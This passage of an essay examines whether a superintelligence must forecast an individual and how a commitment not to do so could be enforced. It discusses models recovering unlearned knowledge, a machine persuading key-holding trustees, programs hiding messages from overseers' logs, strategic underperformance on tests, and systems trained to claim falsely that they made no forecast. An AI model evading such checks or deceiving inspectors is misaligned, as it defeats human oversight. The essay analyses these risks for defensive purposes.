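Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proved something much stronger. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state, each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. Each of its goals is to reach certain states in a given order, whether now, next or eventually, or to complete any one of several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

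An agent counts as competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible. Under the theorem, anyone who can see what such an agent would do for each goal can work out, approximately, the probability of every transition in its environment. Richens and colleagues call these probabilities a world model. Other researchers use the term for video generators and learned simulators too, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

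The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a delivery robot rings Jones's doorbell, and he answers 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the robot the goal of either turning left and then getting at most six answers from ten rings, or turning right and then getting more than six. The robot can't control how often Jones answers, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. The probability of more than six answers is 65%, so the best possible robot turns right. If the experimenter changes "six" to "seven", the probability of at most seven answers is 62%, so the robot turns left.

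From this switch the experimenter can infer that Jones answers between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred rings instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. This works even if the robot never rings the bell, because only its first turn matters. The robot also doesn't have to state a probability or store one explicitly.

Real agents make mistakes, which blur the point at which they switch. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

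|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For Jones's doorbell, where P is 0.7, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 10 could be wrong about P by up to 23 percentage points. At depth 100 the limit is about 7 points. At depth 1,000, even an agent only a tenth as good as the best possible one would be wrong by at most 6.5 points. So an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still know its environment well, provided it fails no more often than the theorem allows.

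The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens one time in a thousand, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 100 could misjudge its probability by about half a percentage point, nearly five times the true figure. The agent could be competent and still treat the event as impossible. The events that the ruler most wanted to foresee, such as the colleague's attack on Jones, may be rare in this way.

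Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. A robot that has to get Jones to the door on its next move needs to know only that ringing works better than knocking. It would ring whether ringing worked 70% of the time or 7%, as long as knocking worked less often. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can put any useful limit on the probability of a transition by watching such an agent, even if it always makes the best choice.

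They tested their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. They add that the theorem shows only that the agent's behavior contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Where the model can have gaps

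*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't observe their whole environment. Random behavior makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still has one if it does more than half as well as the best possible agent.

The extension to agents that can't see everything applies even to an agent that sees nothing, which seems too strong. Cifuentes explains that the goals are about the real state of the world, so an agent that achieves them as reliably as possible has to get the probabilities right whether or not it can see the results. If the goals are about what the agent observes, the conclusion no longer follows. A machine whose goal is for Jones to be content needs to know something about his contentment, but one whose goal is for him to press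 a button marked "satisfied" needs to know only what gets him to press it. Jones might still prefer the first machine, even though it knows more about him.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that even an agent that does well only on average over a suitable set of tasks must keep track of whatever those tasks test. When the agent can't see everything, this includes something like beliefs about what is hidden. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) places the world model in the agent's memory when the agent must work out its task from experience.

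Nayebi also finds a limit to what behavior can reveal. An agent's choices can show how likely Jones is to accept if the employer phones, and how likely he is to accept if the employer writes, but they can't generally show whether, on an occasion when Jones accepted by phone, he would have refused by letter. Molina's God would know the answer, but an agent could do well on all of Nayebi's tests without knowing it.

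More important for Jones, Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop the same point in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that an imperfect agent of a simple kind can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on all goals, however long, and they conclude that real agents know some parts of the world and not others. Their method identifies the transitions that an agent handles well and shows that its model must be accurate there. Elsewhere, a wrong model may fit its behavior equally well.

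In one test, Lu and colleagues had an agent find its way around a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed their check, it reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and some paper in places where it hadn't passed, it often went round in circles.

Leaving things out of a model can help an agent plan. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent able to carry out a set of instructions has a partial model covering what those instructions involve. In their experiments, simulated robots moving blocks on a table earned higher rewards when planning with a partial model than with a full one, because there were fewer possibilities to search.

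A narrow goal doesn't guarantee that a system lacks a model of the people it affects, though. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an agent's behavior carries information about its environment even if the agent is only optimal for a single reward, rather than good at many goals. If that reward depends on Jones, some of the information may be about him.

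### Goals with people in them

These theorems apply to people as well as to doors. If a superintelligence were competent at a wide range of long-term goals whose success depended on what Jones did, its behavior would contain a forecast of Jones, and it couldn't truthfully claim to have none. It could still do without a detailed model of his mind, as Arbital's behaviorist genie would, because the theorems require only accurate probabilities.

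If a machine's goals don't depend on people, the theorems allow it to know nothing about Jones. It can prove mathematical results or design turbines very well without any information about who answers the door. Choosing such goals is a more practical way for designers to keep a machine ignorant of people than giving it goals that depend on them and hoping it won't learn about them.

Many goals depend only on the combined behavior of large numbers of people. Suppose a machine runs the trains for a town where 10,000 people each have an even chance of traveling on a given morning, independently of one another. On about 95% of mornings, between 4,900 and 5,100 of them will travel, so the machine can run enough trains without knowing anything about who will be on them. If many people decide for a shared reason, such as the weather, the machine needs to know about that reason, but it still doesn't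 need to know about any particular passenger.

The theorems also fit habits better than one-time decisions. The experimenter's method relies on goals in which the same thing happens many times. The robot can ring Jones's bell a hundred times, but Jones will get this job offer only once. If nothing like it ever happens again, no goal of the right kind tests the probability that he accepts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent has that probability. Richens and colleagues also assume that the probabilities never change, but Jones might stop answering the door once he learned that a robot was counting how often he did.

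So a machine might be capable without forecasting Jones's most important choices. But if it knows how people like him have chosen and how he has behaved in other matters, those choices may be easy for it to predict. The theorems don't prove that it must learn to predict them, or that it can't.

### Working out what the data leave out

Designers might not be able to keep a machine ignorant of Jones by leaving him out of its data. Experiments suggest that language models can sometimes learn facts that their training text doesn't state.

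Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), using models that newer ones have since surpassed. They gave a city a code name, "City 50337", and trained a model further on only the distances between that city and others. No example identified the city, but the trained model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there eat. A model trained on only individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. The researchers also found that this ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated facts.

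Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained models on examples of risky financial choices. The examples didn't describe the choices as risky, but the trained models described themselves as inclined to take risks.

People also reveal facts about themselves without stating them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models guess attributes such as location, income and sex for 520 Reddit users from their comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complains of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a maneuver that drivers make in Melbourne, so deleting city names from the comment wouldn't have hidden where the writer lived.

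These results are a practical version of the arithmetic about Jones's language course, but they don't show that a model can work out everything its designers leave out. The distances to City 50337 determine its location, but a few hundred comments may not determine what Jones will say to an employer.

### How well machines predict people

The best evidence about forecasting individuals comes from studies that compare a machine's predictions with what the same people said or did. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and lives, the model gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the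 time.

When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore report that the model was 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers (69 divided by 81). Models that knew only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy, though much of it didn't depend on them. In economic games, where people decided how to divide money or whether to trust someone, the models with interviews scored only 66%.

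A later project built "digital twins" of people from richer records. Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of about 2,000 Americans. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation among people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. The detailed records helped the researchers predict how people differed from one another, but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answer.

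Those two results are closer than they look. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a machine that always says yes will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about anyone, but its answers will have no correlation with people's. A machine can get high percentage agreement by knowing how people usually answer, but to get a high correlation it must know how each person differs from the rest.

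Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They then tested it on people whose data it hadn't seen, where it predicted each choice from the person's earlier ones. It gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64% (a geometric average), compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments.

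Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Others reported that its behavior drifts away from human behavior when it generates a whole session of choices instead of predicting the next choice from a real person's record. These are serious objections to using Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less to Jones, since a machine doesn't have to think like him to predict what he will do next.

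Machines do much better at predicting groups than individuals. Park and colleagues reran five published experiments with their participants and with the models of them. Four of the five original findings held up with both the people and the models, and the effect sizes correlated at 0.98. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked a language model to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and it did at least as well on unpublished studies, which it couldn't have memorized.

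Groups are easier to predict than individuals because errors about individuals tend to cancel, as they do for the train passengers. A government could therefore use such a model to learn which of two letters would persuade more people to accept jobs abroad, even if the model predicted Jones's own answer poorly.

### Whether the limits lie in the data or in people

All of these studies used language models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may do better, but how much better depends on why the tested models made mistakes.

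A machine could predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. Suppose Jones has a 90% chance of saying yes each time he faces a certain question. His answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (81% when he says yes twice and 1% when he says no twice), but someone who knows about the 90% and always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. If most people were like Jones, Park's models would have about 20 points to gain, rather than the roughly 12 they would have if people's agreement with themselves were the limit.

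Better data might supply some of that. A two-hour interview leaves out most of a person's life, and a superintelligence with access to Jones's letters, purchases and movements would have far more information. But more data doesn't always help. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 research teams tried to predict how the lives of teenagers in more than 4,000 American families had turned out. They had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best predictions of school grades accounted for about a fifth of the variation and were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four facts.

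Those teams didn't have today's systems. Some of what they missed probably depended on facts that nobody had recorded, and some must have depended on events that happened after the children were nine. However much a system knows about a nine-year-old's family, it can't account for a car accident five years later unless it can predict the accident too.

Even with complete records, the machine couldn't predict the remaining 10% of Jones's answers unless it could tell which occasions were the exceptions. The exceptions might depend on how he slept or what he read that morning, in which case a machine that measured those things could predict them. Or nothing beforehand might determine them, as Swinburne thinks is true of some free choices. The record of Jones's answers alone wouldn't be enough to tell which is true.

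## How a refusal could be made to hold and be believed

Suppose a superintelligence promises not to forecast what Jones will do. The promise protects him only if the machine keeps it even when it later has reasons to look, and it reassures him only if he can tell that the machine has kept it. A private promise guarantees neither. Once Jones has finished planning his library, the machine would gain by studying the plans, whatever it intended before he started, and by Good's theorem it never expects free information to hurt its decisions. Jones also can't tell a machine that will keep its promise from one that won't, because both would make the same promise.

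In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster wrote about people who expect to have bad reasons later. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Elster doesn't count a firm decision to behave well tomorrow as binding oneself. A person has to set up something in the outside world that will stop them, as Ulysses does with the ropes and the wax. The wax keeps the crew from hearing him order them to untie him.

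A machine that only resolves not to look has nothing to stop it from looking later. It could go further and rewrite its own program so that it couldn't look, but if it can still edit the program, it can reverse the change.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling focuses more on how one party convinces another. He describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears the victim will identify him. The victim promises not to, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can expose him if he talks. The victim has to go this far because he can't make himself forget the kidnapper's face, whereas no promise would have been needed if the kidnapper had worn a mask.

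Schelling also observes that a corporation's "right" to be sued is worth having, because people will rely on a promise if they can take the promiser to court. A company that runs a machine can offer this, but a machine that answers to nobody can't.

Designers could try to do better than a promise in five ways. They could keep the information from the machine, remove it later, give the machine a goal for which the information is worthless, keep the forecast away from the part of the machine that decides, or let other people control the data and the computers. In each case, Jones would want to know whether the machine could work out the answer anyway, whether it could undo the arrangement, and whether anyone outside could check.

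### Never supplying the information

Training a machine on data that leave something out is like wearing the mask. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

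The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing subject matter. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

Later work suggests that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. When they removed tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, it was about as good as one trained with one 30th. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered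 models widened with size.

Medicine and biological weapons are easier to filter out of training data because they have distinctive vocabularies, whereas Jones's decision depends on ordinary facts about work, money and family. If designers removed every document that named him, the machine would still learn that half the people who get such offers accept them. Removing everything about how people make choices would leave little to train on.

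A filter also has to remove small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A model can also sometimes reconstruct what its data leave out, as the model that identified Paris from distances alone did.

The larger difficulty is that this kind of ignorance ends when somebody supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, and the models used it well. A machine that knows nothing about Jones on Monday can therefore forecast his choice on Tuesday if it reads his letters, and it needs no help if it can search for them itself. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. They put the cost of making the collection they used, including its accompanying tests, at more than $200,000,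 but the corresponding text about Jones is already in his inbox.

Outsiders could inspect the training data and run the filter themselves, if the developer let them. They would still have to trust that the developer hadn't trained the machine on anything else.

### Removing what the machine has learned

If the machine has already learned about Jones, its developer may try "unlearning", changing the machine so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. Recent tests suggest that unlearning usually hides knowledge without erasing it.

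In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried several methods of making a model with about six billion parameters forget selected text. One method lowered the model's accuracy on that text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. After the researchers trained the model on the text once more, its accuracy returned to about 77%.

This could mean that the model learned the text again. But training on unrelated text, which doesn't contain the missing knowledge, can also bring it back, though more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues found the same difference when they trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A safeguard that scrambled a model's handling of dangerous text soon stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. The scrambled model seems to have kept the knowledge and lost only its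 usual way of retrieving it.

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it can be reversed and whether it damages the model's other knowledge. The useful kind is permanent and leaves that other knowledge intact. They found one case that seemed to qualify, though methods they didn't try might still revive the forgotten knowledge.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, distinguishes approximate unlearning from the more thorough exact unlearning, which usually depends on dividing up the training data in advance and training a separate sub-model on each portion. If Jones asks to be forgotten, the developer can discard the sub-model trained on his data and train a replacement without that data. This amounts to never supplying the information, and it has the same weaknesses. It also fails if the other portions include things Jones's friends wrote about him.

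Even if a machine has forgotten Jones, he may not be able to tell. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) evaluated eleven unlearning methods and found that none met all four of its criteria: the model forgets what it should, it keeps everything else, outsiders can't detect the deletion, and the developer can demonstrate it.

Concealing a deletion matters because the deletion, like the angel's silence, can itself reveal something. If a machine can chat about everyone on Jones's street except Jones, people will guess that he asked it to forget him.

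Tiwary and colleagues' evidence of deletion is the gap between the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the same answer. Their remedy first trains the altered model to widen this gap where it is too small, aiming to make each token of the forgotten answers about 400 times less probable, on average, than under the original model. The *original* model then drafts each reply, and the system rejects any draft whose probabilities under the two models differ too much.

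The combination did well on their tests, but the original model still generates the replies and retains everything it learned about Jones. They conclude that a developer can construct evidence of deletion by design and count this as an advantage. Jones might take it as a reason to distrust such evidence, since it shows that the developer has a second model that rates the old answers as unlikely, but not that the first model is gone.

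### Making the information worthless

Both methods leave a machine that would like to know about Jones if it could. Designers could instead give it a goal that provides no reason to want this knowledge.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether an agent could gain by observing something before it decides. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. Suppose that a letting agency's machine must decide tonight whether to line up a tenant for Jones's house, and that it earns a fee if the tenant is ready when Jones leaves. Jones's wish to live abroad influences both whether he takes the language course and whether he accepts the post. His answer and the machine's decision both influence the fee. To find out whether the machine could gain by knowing about the course:

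1. Add an arrow from the course to the decision, as though the machine could see whether Jones had enrolled.
2. Look for trails from the course to the fee that don't pass through the decision. A trail may follow arrows backward as well as forward.
3. Check whether each trail is blocked. If the machine already observes something in the middle of a trail, that blocks it. The exception is a point where two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the trail unless the machine observes that point or something it leads to.
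4. If every trail is blocked, the machine can't gain by knowing about the course, whatever the probabilities and the fee.

In symbols, where C is the course, D the decision, O whatever else the machine observes, and U whatever it is rewarded for that its decision can affect, the course is worthless if

C ⊥ U | O ∪ {D}

The sign ⊥ means that everything to the right of the bar, taken together, blocks every trail between C and U.

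Here an open trail runs from the course back to Jones's wish, then forward to his answer and the fee, so the machine may have a reason to look. If Jones has told it his answer, the trail is blocked there, and the course is no longer worth knowing about. If the agency instead pays the machine for each house it photographs, Jones's answer doesn't affect its pay, and neither his letters nor his shopping can help it earn more.

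An open trail shows only that the information might be valuable. If lining up a tenant costs nothing, the machine will do it whatever the course is. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test using the diagram alone could be sharper. Their test covers only one decision, and a fact that doesn't help with tonight's decision might help with a later one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to some diagrams with several decisions.

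This approach removes the machine's later reasons to look. It doesn't give the machine a reason to avoid looking, though, so it might still read Jones's letters if they came its way. Designers could fix this by adding a small penalty for looking, since any penalty is enough to deter an agent from looking at information that has no value to it.

Worthless information can still affect what a machine does. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from the high schools they attended. An applicant's race affects which school they attend and affects their grades only through the school. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions, because the program already has the school. Yet if an applicant's race had been different, the school might have been different, and so might the prediction. If the university hides the school from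 the program, race no longer affects the prediction, but adding race as an input would then improve it.

The same could happen with Jones. If the machine's goal still depends on him, hiding one source of information about him makes the remaining sources more valuable and could give the machine a stronger reason to seek them out.

The test also applies only to things that the machine's decision doesn't affect, which rules out Jones's answer if the machine is advising him. For such cases, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) that an agent be rewarded as though its actions had no effect on some sensitive matter, such as a person's opinions.

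Suppose a removals firm's assistant earns 100 if Jones moves abroad and a van is ready. Jones is 60% likely to go if left alone, and 90% likely if the assistant sends him flattering messages about the city he would move to. An ordinary assistant expects to earn 90 if it sends the messages and 60 if it doesn't. If the firm instead pays it according to what Jones would have done without the messages, it expects 60 either way.

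The firm then needs to know what Jones would have done. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how things would have gone under a trustworthy default policy, assuming a simple rule for how they usually change, or assuming they would have stayed the same. Each of these is a forecast, which the designers now have to make instead of the machine.

But the forecast can be crude. If the firm wrongly puts the chance at 50%, the assistant expects 50 whether or not it flatters Jones, so it still has no reason to flatter him. If the firm uses the same 50% for everyone who gets such an offer, nothing about Jones affects the assistant's pay, so information about him is worthless to it. With so crude a forecast, though, vans will often go to the wrong houses.

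Path-specific objectives remove an agent's motive for influencing people but leave its knowledge in place. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but it still keeps track of the person and takes the short path if they end up in the river by accident. In another simulation, such objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes caused by a recommendation system, though even random recommendations changed those tastes somewhat.

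*MONA* (2025) uses the same kind of diagram for an agent that takes many steps and proves that if each step earns its reward separately, the agent gains nothing by controlling what happens later. An overseer who approves the steps, rather than the agent, has to think about the later effects.

Outsiders could check the diagram and the payment scheme, but it is harder to check whether training has given the machine the goal its designers wrote down.

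### Separating the forecast from the decision

It is easier to divide a machine than God's mind into one part that knows what Jones will do and another that deals with him. One program could make forecasts and another could decide what to do, with a gate limiting what information passes between them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for dangerous science. A company could train its model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts.

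Designers would also have to keep Jones's letters away from the deciding program. If it could read them, it could make its own forecast, and the separation would achieve nothing.

The deciding program might also recover the forecast from harmless-looking answers. Suppose it is planning the town's housing and may ask only how many people are likely to move away. The forecasting program adds up everyone's probabilities and answers 412.30. The deciding program then asks about everyone except Jones, and the answer is 411.32. The difference, 0.98, is the forecast for Jones.

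The gate could hide him by adding random noise to each answer, typically about ten people either way. But if the deciding program could repeat a query 10,000 times and get fresh noise each time, it could average the answers and reduce the noise to about a tenth of a person. The gate therefore also has to limit the number of queries, or give the same noisy answer whenever a query is repeated.

Whoever controls the gate can undo the separation. If the machine controls it, the machine is like a person who gives a friend his diary but can ask for it back. If people control it, they can log everything that passes through, which is probably the most useful feature of the arrangement. Nobody can read through a superintelligence's thoughts, but a person could read a log of a few hundred yes-or-no answers. The forecasting program could still help the other one cheat by hiding a message in those answers,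 or in how long it took to give them.

### Leaving the data and the computers with others

Just as Ulysses relied on his crew to keep him tied up, the machine could leave Jones's letters with people who would hand them over only in an emergency. It could not change this by changing its mind.

The machine's best way around the refusal would be to persuade the trustees. Suppose that five trustees hold parts of a key, and any three of them can unlock the letters. If the machine has a 10% chance of persuading each trustee, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. If one argument works on all of them or on none, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single trustee. AI systems have already done well against champion debaters, so the trustees should probably not let the machine talk to them freely. Cutting off all communication would be safer, but then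 the trustees couldn't hear about an emergency.

Limits on computing power are less helpful. A detailed simulation of Jones might need a great deal of it, so a limit could prevent the machine from creating a second Jones, but a forecast needs very little. Anyone can work out the 98% forecast by hand from the language course, the house valuation and the abandoned job search.

The machine might also learn about Jones from public records, or from other people who mention him. Outsiders hold the locks, so they can check them, but they can't easily check that nobody copied the letters before locking them away.

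### Showing that a machine doesn't know

If Jones asks a machine for his old address and it tells him, it knows the address. If it doesn't tell him, it may not know, it may be concealing the answer, or Jones may have asked the wrong way. O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, because a better attack might have brought out knowledge that theirs missed.

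Psychologists face a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss. One method is to ask 100 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who doesn't know the answers will get about 50 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 30 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 25,000 tries. But a faker who understands the test, as a superintelligence would, will aim for 50.

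Training a machine to be honest about what it knows would help, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that one natural approach can't guarantee honesty. The paper's example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. The developers reward it for correct answers about temperature and rainfall, which they can check, and then ask it whether the sun was shining, which they can't. The system may have learned to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer its developers would judge correct. Either way, it gives the same answers whenever the developers can check, so the rewards can't favor one over the other.

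Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behavior alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always right. The result doesn't show that honest systems are unlikely, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. For Jones, it means that a machine could pass every inspection an honest machine would pass if it were trained to say "I have made no forecast" whenever its inspectors would believe it.

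Many systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it doesn't prove that a system didn't estimate something, because the system can make an estimate without writing it down.

Even an inspector who could examine everything inside the machine might learn less than Jones wants. If the machine makes forecasts only when it needs them, the inspector will find none today, but the machine could make one a moment after he leaves. He would do better to check whether the machine can access the letters.

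### Erasure that can be proved

In one narrow case, it is possible to prove that someone has given up the chance to learn something. Suppose Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and later wants proof that he has deleted it. With ordinary data this is impossible, because Bob can keep a copy. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare this with a locked safe. If Alice gave Bob a safe without the key, he could prove that he would never read what was inside by giving the safe back. They show how to send a message that works like the safe, using the fact that nobody can, in general, copy the state of a quantum particle. Simplified, it goes like this:

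1. Alice writes a random bit, 0 or 1, on each of a series of particles. She can write a bit in either of two ways, which I'll call upright and slanted. Anyone who reads a particle the way she wrote it gets the right bit. Reading it the other way gives a random result and destroys what was there.
2. She uses the upright bits to scramble the message and keeps the slanted bits as a check. Bob doesn't know which particles are which.
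3. To delete the message, Bob reads every particle the slanted way and sends Alice the results. This destroys the upright bits.
4. Alice compares his results with the slanted bits she wrote. If Bob had tried to save the message by reading everything the upright way, each check bit would have only an even chance of being right. With 20 check bits, he would pass about once in a million tries.
5. Alice can now publish the key, and Bob still can't read the message.

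Bob might try to save a few of the upright bits, so the full scheme scrambles the message to make those few useless.

Bob has to send his results before he gets the key, because if he had the key and the particles at the same time, he could read the message and still produce a convincing proof of deletion. The method therefore proves that he will never read the message. It can't prove that he has forgotten a message he has already read, so it applies to a God who declines to look at the future but not to one who forgets it.

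Jones could use something like this for emergencies. Each month he might give the machine his letters in this form and leave the key with his trustees, who would release it if he were in danger. If the month passed without an emergency, the machine would send its proof of deletion, and everyone would know that it could never read that copy. But the proof doesn't cover the ordinary copies on his computer and on the computers of everyone he wrote to.

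The original scheme also needs a fresh key for every message, at least as long as the message itself, according to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026). *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) adapts the scheme to public-key encryption, which doesn't require the sender and receiver to share a secret beforehand, and even to ordinary communication. These versions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, which is less safe to assume when the other party is a superintelligence.

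### Laws against predicting people

Governments have begun to forbid some forecasts of people's behavior. In 2019 France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they decide cases. The rulings are still public, so a lawyer can read two hundred decisions by one judge and form an impression of her, but the law is aimed at compiling them into a profile.

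Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. So the police could not use a machine to pick out Jones's colleague based only on his violent temperament, but they could use one to help sort the evidence if he had already tried to break into Jones's house. Because of the word "solely", a system that also uses another kind of evidence may escape the ban.

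Both laws are meant to make forecasting not worth doing, but neither makes anyone ignorant. When the chance of an attack was 20%, looking into the colleague's plans was worth 8 units to the ruler. If the penalty for looking illegally were 100 units and the chance of getting caught were 5%, the expected penalty would be 5 units, so the ruler would still look. A 10% chance of getting caught would raise the expected penalty to 10 units, which would be enough to deter the ruler.

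A company that sells its forecasts is likely to get caught because it needs customers, but a machine that makes a forecast and tells nobody probably won't be. These laws are therefore better suited to firms than to a superintelligence acting privately. They also depend on courts that can punish violators, so if the ruler is stronger than the courts, Jones again has to rely on the ruler's promise.

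Designers would probably have to combine several of these means, because each leaves Jones with at least one unsatisfactory answer.

| Means | Could the machine work out the answer anyway? | Could it undo the arrangement? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never supplying the information | Often, from base rates, scraps or letters it reads later | Yes, if it can search or ask | They can inspect the data, but can't rule out other data |
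| Unlearning | Often, because the knowledge may only be hidden | Probably, if it can retrain itself | Hardly, since developers can construct the evidence |
| A goal for which the information is worthless | Yes, but it gains nothing by doing so | It has no reason to, for the sake of the information | They can check the intended goal more easily than the learned one |
| Separating forecast from decision | Sometimes, from the answers that pass the gate | Only if it controls the gate | Yes, from the log, apart from hidden messages |
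| Data and computers held by others | Sometimes, from public records and other people | Only by winning over the people who hold them | Yes for the locks, but not for earlier copies |
| Certified deletion of an unread message | Only from other sources | No | Yes, for that copy |
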